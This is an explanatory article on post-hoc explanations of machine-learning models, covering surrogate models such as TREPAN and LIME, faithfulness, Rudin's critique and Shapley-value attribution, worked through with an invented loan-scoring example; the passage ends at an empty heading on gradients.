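# Three Kinds of Post-Hoc Explanation: Input-Output Relations, Examples and Human Concepts

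## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what are the three kinds?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, made after training and without changing the model. People need such explanations because they use models whose calculations nobody can follow. A lender may score applicants with such a model, or a hospital may read scans with one, and the applicant or doctor may ask why it produced a particular output. Research on these explanations belongs to the field of explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) trace the abbreviation to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, their review of more than 50 earlier surveys. They say it became popular after DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a paper on the subject.

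Post-hoc explanations differ in what a person learns from them. Some describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Others present cases that resemble or contrast with the one being explained. A third kind relates the model's internal activity to concepts people already have.

### Models, layers and gradients

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that takes inputs, such as an applicant's income and debt, and returns an output, such as a score. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, the dominant form, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the correct answers in a collection of past cases, the training data. After that the parameters stay fixed, and people use the model on new cases. According to Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators of an older rule-based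 program fully determine its predictions, whereas the creators of a learning algorithm specify only how it learns to predict.

An invented loan model is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, both in thousands:

score = income − 2 × debt, minus a further 10 if income is below 40 and debt is above 10

The lender approves applicants who score at least 20. An applicant with income 38 and debt 12 scores 38 − 24 − 10 = 4, so the lender refuses. This formula is short enough to understand without a post-hoc explanation. That makes it a good example, because anyone can compare an explanation of the refusal with what the model computes.

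Many current models are neural networks, which calculate in stages called layers. The input layer holds the inputs, hidden layers process them, and the output layer returns the prediction. Each layer consists of units, and each unit uses some of the parameters to combine numbers from the previous layer into a new number, which it passes on. The numbers a network computes internally while processing one input are its activations. Unlike the parameters, activations differ from one applicant to the next. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) uses $f(x)$ for the output on an input $x$ and $f^{[\ell]}(x)$ for the activations in layer $\ell$.

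The loan model can be written as a tiny network with one hidden unit. The unit's activation is 1 when income is below 40 and debt is above 10, and 0 otherwise. The output is income − 2 × debt − 10 × activation. For the refused applicant, the activation is 1. The units of a large network can't be read this way. Beisbart and Räz note that scientists can know every parameter and still not understand the network, because its units interact in ways too complex to match their activity easily to features that people recognise. Some regularities do exist in networks that classify images. According to Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, early layers represent colours, patterns and shapes, and later layers more complex things such as horses.

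Another tool that recurs throughout the subject is the gradient, a list of rates, one for each input. Each rate is how fast the output changes per unit of change in that input, when the change is tiny and the other inputs stay fixed. For the refused applicant, the gradient is 1 for income and −2 for debt. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that people usually care about larger changes, and that the gradient is a good guide to these only if the model is roughly linear over that distance. The loan model is not roughly linear between incomes of 38 and 40. Going by the gradient, that rise should add 2 points, but it adds 12, taking the score from 4 to 16, because the further deduction no longer applies at 40.

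### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

The usual starting point for sorting explanations is a distinction from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton divided what researchers had been calling interpretability into transparency, which answers the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?"

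Lipton describes three levels of transparency in this sense. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if mathematicians understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it settles on a unique solution. The loan model easily passes the first two tests. A transparent model is one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree. Lipton argues that no type of model is automatically transparent. A very deep decision tree, or a linear formula with a vast number of inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

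Post-hoc explanations often give useful information without describing the model's mechanism. Lipton compares them with the reasons people give for their own decisions, which can be informative even though nobody can inspect the workings of the brain that produced them. They let a lender or hospital keep an accurate but opaque model. However, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that the explanation is an output of the explanation method, not the model, so it may misrepresent what the model does.

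Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, use a harsher name, "post-hoc rationalisation", for explanations from a source that has no more information about the decision process than any outside observer. At the other end of their scale are "introspective" explanations, which come from the same process as the decision. They concede that an introspective explanation isn't necessarily useful. A printout of all the weights and activations in a deep network would be entirely accurate but unusable for nearly any real problem.

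Lipton calls the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation "not absolute", and some later research has features of both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. This work is post hoc in that it typically starts from a finished model, but it shares the aim of transparency.

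A reader also has to watch the word "transparency" itself, because some writers use it for less than Lipton does. The University of York's *Interpretability techniques* keeps to the strict sense, in which a system is transparent if we understand how it works. Héder, writing in the magazine *ERCIM News*, uses a looser one. There, a successful surrogate, meaning a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex one, makes the entire model transparent, since people can then predict its behaviour on inputs they have only imagined. (Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, mean something different again: openness about data, training and code.)

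The loan model shows how much the strict and loose senses can differ. The simple rule "approve if income − 2 × debt is at least 20" gives the same decision as the model for every possible applicant, because the model's further deduction applies only when income is below 40 and debt is above 10, and income − 2 × debt is then already under 20. A person who has the rule can therefore predict every approval and refusal without learning that the hidden unit exists. That person knows which inputs go with which outputs, but not how the model works. The missing knowledge would matter if the lender lowered the pass mark to 10. The rule would then give the refused applicant 14 points and an approval, while the model would still give 4 and a refusal.

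### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Héder suggests that "local" is the better-motivated term because it refers to distance in a mathematical space, where an explanation made for one input should also work for nearby inputs. "Global" is probably used just as the opposite of "local".

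How close an input must be for a local explanation to hold depends on the model, and the explanation usually doesn't include that distance. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in *Communications of the ACM*, warns that with some image classifiers, changing a single pixel may produce a very different map of the regions that mattered. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows more generally that common local explanations, including gradients, are not informative if one assumes little or nothing about the model. In the loan example, someone who knew only the applicant's gradient could not rule out the 12-point jump at an income of 40. Local explanations become informative once one knows that the model is well behaved, for instance that its gradients and curvature are small. The paper also conjectures that a model can have useful local explanations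 for every input only if it is already simple.

Holmberg and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that many local explanations can add up to a global understanding over time, much as a family comes to trust a dog around the children through repeated experience. The comparison also seems to illustrate a limit of this approach, perhaps unintentionally, because a long run of good behavior is weak evidence of how the dog will act in a new situation.

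Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have one without the other. If the lender blamed the refusal on a short employment history, the applicant might believe it, even though employment history is not among the model's inputs. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that anyone who tunes explanations to please their audience may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". It compares these to officials' explanations of university admissions decisions, which cited virtues such as leadership but often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

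There is evidence that plausible explanations have misled researchers too. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe a 2018 study of methods that highlight the important regions of an image. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that many of these methods produced similar pictures for a trained network and for an untrained one, whose predictions are random. Kim and Doshi-Velez think this went unnoticed partly because the pictures showed what people expected to see. *What is interpretability*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, suggests that without a good way to validate the results, a method can drift towards persuading people in this way even if no researcher intends it.

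We test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the model's inputs or activations and observing the output. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict the effect of the change to within a tolerance $\xi$ fixed beforehand, so that $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$, where $\Delta$ is the observed effect and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted effect. For the rise in income from 38 to 40, the gradient misses by 12 − 2 = 10 points, which is half the pass mark. The second condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the changed input. Setting the applicant's income to 0 to see what income contributes would break this condition if no past applicant had an income near 0, because the result would show how the model extrapolates rather than what part income played in this refusal.

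Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only how the model behaves. Lipton cites a case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. An explanation reporting that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have been faithful. But the pattern arose because those patients received more aggressive treatment, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger.

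### The three kinds

An input-output explanation describes how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. It often does so through a proxy relation, a simplified account of that dependence which takes the place of the model's full computation. An example-based explanation consists of one or more cases, real or constructed. A concept-based explanation relates a model's activations or outputs to a concept people use, such as "striped"; in the terms of *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), concepts replace the features of the data as the explanation's vocabulary. The refused applicant might receive any of these:

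- Input-output: "Each thousand of debt takes two points off your score and each thousand of income adds only one, so a debt of 12 is too much for an income of 38."
- Example-based: "The lender also refused an applicant with income 36 and debt 11, and would have approved you with a debt of 9."
- Concept-based: "An inner unit of the model switches on for applicants whom loan officers would call financially strained, and it switched on for you."

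All of these are accurate but incomplete. The input-output sentence omits the further deduction, so it implies a score of 14. The cases are correct (they score 4 and 20), but many different formulas would fit them equally well.

Only the concept-based sentence refers to the hidden unit, and it could easily mislead the applicant about the unit's importance. Without the unit the score would have been 14, and the lender would still have refused. The unit's label is also questionable, because loan officers might well call someone with income 45 and debt 20 strained, yet the unit stays off for that person. Madsen and colleagues treat this as a separate question, semantic faithfulness, which is whether the human description fits what it describes inside the model. Their example is a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. A researcher could predict exactly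 what changing such a variable would do and still have the wrong name for it.

The three-way division resembles several earlier ones without matching any exactly. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* lists four forms of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisation, local explanations and examples. This list is based partly on presentation, so a sentence and a picture with the same content fall into different categories. Yeh and colleagues sort by content. They put most post-hoc explanations into three categories: those that attribute an output to input features, those that attribute it to training examples, and those that answer "what if" questions with counterfactuals. A counterfactual explanation presents a case close to the one decided but with a different model output, like the applicant with a debt of 9. They then add concept-based explanations, because importance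 weights for pixels or training examples may not be at the level of abstraction at which people think. These four categories become three if counterfactuals are grouped with examples, since both present the reader with a case.

Published classifications divide post-hoc explanations differently, but Madsen and colleagues come close to the same three kinds. They want a user to be able to ask, for any output, which parts of the input mattered, which topics or ideas were responsible, and which training data resemble it. They built their language model, Steerling-8B, to support these questions from the start, and they note that post-hoc methods exist for each question in ordinary models. Their third question covers only examples retrieved from the training set, so it excludes constructed examples, such as the same applicant with a smaller debt.

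## What does a simpler stand-in model reveal about a complex one?

To build a surrogate model, a researcher runs many inputs through the complex model, records the outputs, and fits a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, to those outputs rather than to the true outcomes. If the surrogate imitates the original well, people can read it instead. The researcher doesn't need to see the original's parameters or activations, so this works even on someone else's model, as long as the owner allows queries.

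### Imitating the whole model

An early method for building global surrogates is TREPAN, from 1996. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, use a trained neural network as an oracle, meaning a source that will classify any case they put to it, and grow a decision tree from its answers. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm has only the training data, which it splits into smaller and smaller groups, so it chooses the lower questions in the tree on the basis of very few cases. TREPAN can make up more. For each branch it generates new cases that meet all the conditions leading there, gets the network's classification of each, and considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing the next question. It always extends the tree at the branch $n$ with the highest value of

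$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the estimated share of those cases where the tree and the network agree. A branch stops growing when almost all its cases fall into one class, and the whole tree stops growing once it has 15 questions.

Fidelity is also the usual measure of a finished surrogate. For a classifier, it is the share of test cases on which the surrogate and the original give the same answer. For numerical outputs, researchers typically use the average squared difference between their outputs, or $R^2$, which is 1 when the surrogate matches perfectly. A surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces all of the original's mistakes, so these measures do not show how accurate it is. On four data sets, covering heart disease, congressional voting and two DNA problems, TREPAN's trees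 agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases, using about 9 to 12 questions on average. They were also more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm grew directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, TREPAN's tree 81.8% and the standard tree 71.0%.

When a simple decision tree stands in for the loan model, the two tend to disagree on close decisions. Suppose incomes run from 20 to 80 and debts from 0 to 30, with all combinations equally common. A tree with a single question, "is income at least 50?", matches the model's decision for 75% of applicants. A tree with three questions approves debts up to 22.5 if income is at least 50, and up to 7.5 otherwise, which matches the model 87.5% of the time. Seven questions can get to about 94%. No tree of this kind reaches 100%, because each question concerns one input, while the line between approval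 and refusal (income = 20 + 2 × debt) is diagonal. The tree approximates that line with a staircase, so its errors are all close to the line, among people who narrowly pass or fail. For example, an applicant with income 44 and debt 12 scores exactly 20, so the lender approves, but the three-question tree predicts a refusal. Overall fidelity is therefore a poor guide to how well the tree matches the model on close decisions, which are probably the ones people most want explained.

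A high-fidelity surrogate may also rely on different inputs from the original. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of condensing a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. They used 67 benchmark data sets and 11 simulations in which they knew which inputs mattered. No method was best at everything. For classification, inTrees, which extracts a set of rules from the forest, performed best overall on the benchmarks. But in the simulations, a method that picks out the forest's most typical tree came closest to matching the forest's own use of inputs. They conclude that similar predictions aren't enough to explain a forest.

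### Imitating the model near one case

A local surrogate only has to imitate the model around one input, which is much easier than imitating it everywhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain how a model classified a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and runs the model on each one. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which words are present, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. For images, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words.

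Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$, within a class $G$ of simple models, that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term is the surrogate's error near the input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

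In this expression, $f$ is the complex model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input, and $z'$ records which parts of the input remain in that copy. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original input grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity in the surrogate. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues apply no penalty to a surrogate that uses up to $K$ words and rule out any that uses more. Searching every set of $K$ words would take too long, so LIME first selects promising words with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected words. These weights are also a feature attribution, and LIME shares its mathematical form with several other attribution methods, including those based on Shapley values.

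LIME can expose faults that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and was right about 94% of posts not used in training. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The model had learned from the posts' headers, so it was unlikely to work outside this dataset.

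To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words for any document, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words on average. The test was fairly easy because it checked only which words mattered, not how much, and the models were already simple. The researchers also concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a weighted sum may not be able to explain it faithfully.

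The refused loan applicant, with income 38 and debt 12, is in that position. With the applicant's gradient of 1 for income and −2 for debt, the local surrogate is

score ≈ 4 + (income − 38) − 2 × (debt − 12)

According to the surrogate, the applicant would need 16 more income or 8 less debt to be approved. But 6 more income or 3 less debt is enough, because either change also removes the further deduction of 10. The surrogate gives exactly the model's score wherever income is below 40 and debt is above 10, but it goes wrong when someone uses it to plan a change that takes the applicant outside that range.

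### How near is near?

A wider neighbourhood includes applicants without the further deduction, which changes the surrogate. The table shows the best straight-line fit to the model's scores when debt is held at 12 and incomes are spread evenly over a range centred on 38. All incomes in the range count equally here, whereas LIME would give less weight to more distant ones.

| Incomes included | Points per extra thousand of income | Applicant's score on the fitted line (true score: 4) | Extra income needed for approval (true figure: 6) |
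|---|---|---|---|
| 37 to 39 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 34 to 42 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 32 to 44 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 18 to 58 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

Each line in the table is the best one for its range, so there is no single correct weight for income. The line for the narrowest range gets the applicant's score right but gives the worst advice. The line for the range from 32 to 44 almost doubles the score but happens to give perfect advice. Someone who wants to know how the model treats tiny changes should prefer the line for the narrowest range, while someone who wants a loan should prefer the one for 32 to 44.

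According to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), LIME's default width is $\sigma = \tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, so it is the same for a smooth model as for one with sudden jumps. The paper's method, HF-LIME, fits more flexible surrogates and had significantly lower error than LIME on every data set and classifier tested. This improves fidelity, but flexible surrogates are usually harder to read than a short list of weights.

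A surrogate's average fidelity can also hide how well it performs near the input it is meant to explain. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network on two-dimensional data and fitted surrogates around 50 points almost exactly on its decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a short distance of the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test cases were that close, so they hardly affected the average. The set-up probably makes the problem look worse than it often is, because Burger chose the hardest points and spread the cases widely around them, without giving nearby cases extra weight as LIME does. Still, a small change in the input can alter the decision at these points, and the error there is easy to report separately.

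Explanations can also be unstable, meaning that they change when someone repeats the procedure. LIME relies on random samples, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned about the resulting uncertainty. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) treats stability as separate from fidelity, and Burger's second set of results suggests that this is right. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people in US census data, drawing each sample from similar people in the data. A fresh sample changed the feature with the largest weight in 8% of cases. Shuffling each feature separately, which breaks up natural combinations such as age and marital status, changed it in 20%. Yet the mean squared error, which measures fidelity, stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. So two surrogates can imitate a model equally well but give the largest weight to different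 features.

When Burger switched to LIME's own way of generating cases, the top feature differed from the baseline in 90% of explanations and the error rose to 0.017. The switch changed several things at once, including how far the generated cases were from the person and which population they resembled, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often the top feature changes when someone reruns LIME.

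Part of the trouble is that many generated cases are unrealistic. A detector flagged 36% of LIME's cases as unusual, compared with 10% of real people it had not seen before. In another of Burger's tests, adding random noise to five numerical features produced impossible people 73% of the time, mostly because their capital gains or losses were negative. LIME's generator, tested on a different set of features, produced impossible people only 0.2% of the time. A surrogate trained on unrealistic cases may describe how the model extrapolates, which Madsen and colleagues' validity condition is meant to rule out.

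### Surrogates for language models

A prompt to a language model may contain hundreds of words whose effects depend on one another. For example, "not" and "good" together have an effect that neither has alone, which a weighted sum of individual words can't represent. *SPEX* (2025) describes surrogates that include terms for combinations of words, and these were much more faithful than LIME's on a sentiment task. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), found that about 200 terms were often about as faithful as a far larger set. That is a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, but far more than a person can keep in mind.

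Free-text output has no score for a surrogate to imitate. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) instead measures how far the output moves when the prompt changes and fits the surrogate to those distances. In *Learning to Explain* (2025), the surrogate for a language model that classifies text consists of typical sentences, so it also uses elements of the other kinds of explanation.

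Explaining a large model with thousands of queries can be expensive. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) proposes querying a cheaper language model instead, once a screening step confirms that it is a suitable replacement for the task. This cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to 88%.

Such savings are only worthwhile if the two models respond to the same things for the same reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested whether open language models, whose parameters anyone can inspect, can explain closed ones. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes", then how that preference shifted when they removed one sentence at a time. For each pair of models they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's figures explained by a straight-line fit to the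 other's. The median was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. The second figure was lower for every pair, which means that models that agree on an answer often rely on different parts of the passage.

Chlenski and colleagues add that the first figure is somewhat inflated, because two models that usually answer correctly will agree a lot for that reason alone. Among questions with the same correct answer the gap narrows, and when both models are right it reverses. They also found that attention, which is roughly how much a model draws on each part of its input, followed very similar patterns across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90. But one model's attention typically accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how another responded to missing sentences. A researcher who compared only the attention patterns would have been far too confident that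 one model could explain another.

### Must an explanation be true?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this approach is a mistake when the stakes are high, because such explanations "must be wrong". A completely faithful surrogate would equal the original and make it unnecessary, so any surrogate worth having alongside the original is inaccurate somewhere. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't rely on any of them.

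Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data Rudin has examined, so a surrogate can depend on race even if the model it imitates uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and preferably avoiding the need for them. A transparent model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

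These arguments differ in strength. The point about the 10% can be partly answered, because anyone who can query the original model can check whether the surrogate agrees with it on a given case. That check would reveal the loan tree's error about the applicant with income 44. The claim that explanations must be wrong is true of a simplified account of a whole model, but not of every local one. For example, "For incomes below 40 and debts above 10, the score is income − 2 × debt − 10" is simpler than the loan model and entirely correct. The COMPAS argument is much harder to answer, because even complete agreement on outputs doesn't show that two models use the same inputs. The results on random forests and language models support this.

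A surrogate is therefore much less likely to mislead people who know its range. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates with scientific models. Engineers use Newtonian physics every day, even though it is false, because they know at which scales and precisions it breaks down. Users of a surrogate likewise need to know where it is reliable, where it fails, and where nobody has checked. Making the surrogate simpler or extending its range generally makes it less accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues think an expert who knows the limits can learn more from a surrogate than from an explanation of a single decision, because the surrogate answers many "what if" questions. But they object that researchers rarely test and document these limits, and that a lay person who receives a surrogate without them may be worse off than with no explanation.

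Beisbart and Räz describe a more general, philosophical version of this problem. An explanation of a deep network seems to be either too complicated to use or false, and it's puzzling how a false explanation could help anyone. They suggest reserving the word "explanation" for true accounts, while allowing that people can gain some understanding from false ones. They draw on the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, who pointed out that someone can use an inaccurate model without believing anything false, by keeping in mind how it is inaccurate. They acknowledge that this won't satisfy philosophers who think that understanding something is basically knowing its explanation.

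Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, accepts Rudin's premise that surrogates are always false but argues that this doesn't matter much, because they only need to be "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. On this view, understanding a system means being able to use what one knows about it, for instance to work out what would have changed the result. This definition is attractive partly because one can test it. The refused applicant who relies on the narrow local surrogate fails the test, because 16 is the wrong answer to "how much more income do I need?". An applicant who has the rule "income − 2 × debt must be at least 20" passes, even though the rule omits the model's hidden unit.

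Páez uses this test to defend global surrogates such as short decision trees. Páez thinks local methods such as LIME do badly because they list the relevant features without showing how they combine. The evidence is mixed, however. In an experiment Páez cites, van der Waa and colleagues gave people rules describing a system's advice. The rules helped people identify the decisive factor in a piece of advice but not predict the advice in new situations, and prediction seems closer to what Páez means by understanding.

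*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers another reply to Rudin. Oh proposes "bounded factivity", the idea that an explanation should be true within openly stated limits. Oh also argues that people who accept a transparent model, which simplifies the world, should accept a surrogate, which simplifies a model. The comparison is weaker for decisions about people.

A lender that uses a transparent model can give the real reason for refusing a loan, even if the model is wrong about who will repay. If the lender uses a surrogate to explain a complex model, the reason it gives may not be the real one.

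Oh limits the defence to science, where researchers can test a hypothesis independently of the model that suggested it. The main example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Klein and colleagues. Explanations of their network highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and statistical tests then confirmed that the two are closer together in people with type 2 diabetes. Oh admits that this is a single case and that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet. The study also used attention and attribution methods, so it supports surrogates only indirectly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that on several data sets, surrogates with high fidelity to a network failed to capture what made the network predict better than simple models. Some predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A scientist who studied such a surrogate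 could therefore miss the pattern behind the network's better predictions.

### What a surrogate can support

Claims about a model's outputs hold up best against these objections, provided that they specify a range of cases and the error measured within it. Claims about the model's mechanism don't hold up, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Claims about which inputs a model uses fall in between, and how well they hold up depends largely on where the cases come from. ProPublica had to use real defendants, whose race, age and criminal history are correlated, but a researcher who can query a model freely can invent cases in which these vary independently.

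Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, used surrogates to study three language models that newer ones have since replaced. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random age, sex, race and creatinine level (a blood measurement), and asked each model to estimate how well the patients' kidneys were filtering. Doctors once used a formula that raised this estimate by about 16% for Black patients, an adjustment medical societies have since rejected. The researchers fitted a surrogate with the same form as that formula. In otherwise similar patients, GPT-4's estimates were 15% higher for Black patients than for white ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 23% higher, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were less than 1% higher.

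Rudin's objection to the COMPAS analysis carries little weight here, because race was one of the inputs and the random choice separated it from the others. But the surrogate's figure for race is an average over all the imaginary patients, so it can't show whether a model makes the adjustment for everyone or a larger one for only some of them.

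## How is one output divided among its inputs?

Feature attribution is the usual tool for explaining a single output, such as one patient's estimate, which an average over thousands of imaginary patients doesn't explain. It gives each input a number for its contribution to that output. The refused loan applicant, who scored 4, would get one number for an income of 38 and another for a debt of 12.

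Such numbers need a point of comparison, because "your debt lowered your score by 19 points" is incomplete without the level of debt used for comparison. Many methods therefore use a baseline, a reference input that represents a neutral or typical case. Suppose the lender compares the applicant, who scores 4, with someone who has income 50 and debt 5 and scores 40. The difference is 4 − 40 = −36 points, which the method must divide between income and debt.

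### Removing one input at a time

The simplest approach is to remove an input and see how the output changes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an early example from 2014, Occlusion, which covers part of a photograph with a grey square and measures the effect on the prediction. Most models can't run with an input missing, so something has to take its place. For the loan model, that can be the baseline's value, and the whole analysis needs only four scores:

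| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (baseline) | 5 (baseline) | 40 |
| 38 (applicant) | 5 (baseline) | 28 |
| 50 (baseline) | 12 (applicant) | 26 |
| 38 (applicant) | 12 (applicant) | 4 |

Giving the applicant the baseline's income raises the score from 4 to 26, so this method assigns −22 to income. Giving the applicant the baseline's debt raises it to 28, so debt gets −24. These add up to −46, 10 more than the gap, because either change cancels the model's further deduction and the method counts it twice. If the lender instead starts from the baseline and changes one input at a time, income gets −12 and debt gets −14. The total is then 10 short, because neither change triggers the deduction by itself.

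### Shapley values

Changing income lowers the loan model's output by 12 points if debt has not yet changed, and by 22 if it has. Lloyd Shapley addressed this kind of problem in 1953 for players who share the winnings of a game. He averaged each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. Income and debt can change in two orders. If income changes first, it accounts for −12 and debt for −24. If debt changes first, it accounts for −14 and income for −22. The averages, called Shapley values, are −17 for income and −19 for debt, which add up to the total change of −36.

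With $M$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

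Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular method SHAP on this formula. They showed that, once one has settled how to remove inputs, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the baseline's output add up to the output being explained.
- Missingness: an input that is absent gets zero.
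- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution doesn't fall.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, since 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples subsets and estimates the values by regression, as LIME does, but with weights that follow from the three properties:

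$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fitted formula must match the baseline's score and the applicant's exactly. In the loan case, the formula is "40, minus 17 if income changes, minus 19 if debt changes". It predicts 23 for the person with only the lower income and 21 for the person with only the higher debt, while the model gives 28 and 26. The Shapley values are therefore the weights of a small surrogate that matches the model for two of the four people in the table and is 5 points too low for the other two.

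### Compared with whom?

A different baseline gives different numbers. Someone with income 60 and debt 20 scores 20, just enough for approval. The refused applicant scores 16 less. Changing only this person's income to the applicant's takes the score from 20 to −12, and changing only the debt takes it to 36, so the Shapley values are −32 for income and +16 for debt. The applicant's debt now counts in their favour. Both sets of numbers are correct, because the applicant's debt of 12 is higher than the earlier baseline's 5 but lower than this one's 20. A lender could therefore choose the baseline that gives the reason it prefers.

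SHAP commonly averages over a sample of baseline cases. This avoids relying on one arbitrary person but can hide how much the attributions differ from one baseline to another. If these two people made up the whole sample, the attributions would be −24.5 for income and −1.5 for debt, and debt would look almost irrelevant.

A missing input's value can also be drawn from all the baseline cases, or only from those that resemble the applicant on the remaining inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only if the inputs are statistically independent. Ignoring the remaining inputs can produce unrealistic combinations, which Madsen and colleagues warn against in their validity condition. Drawing from similar cases avoids this but can credit an input the model never uses. As in Rudin's point about COMPAS, race can get a share merely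 because it is correlated with criminal history.

### Gradients and saliency maps

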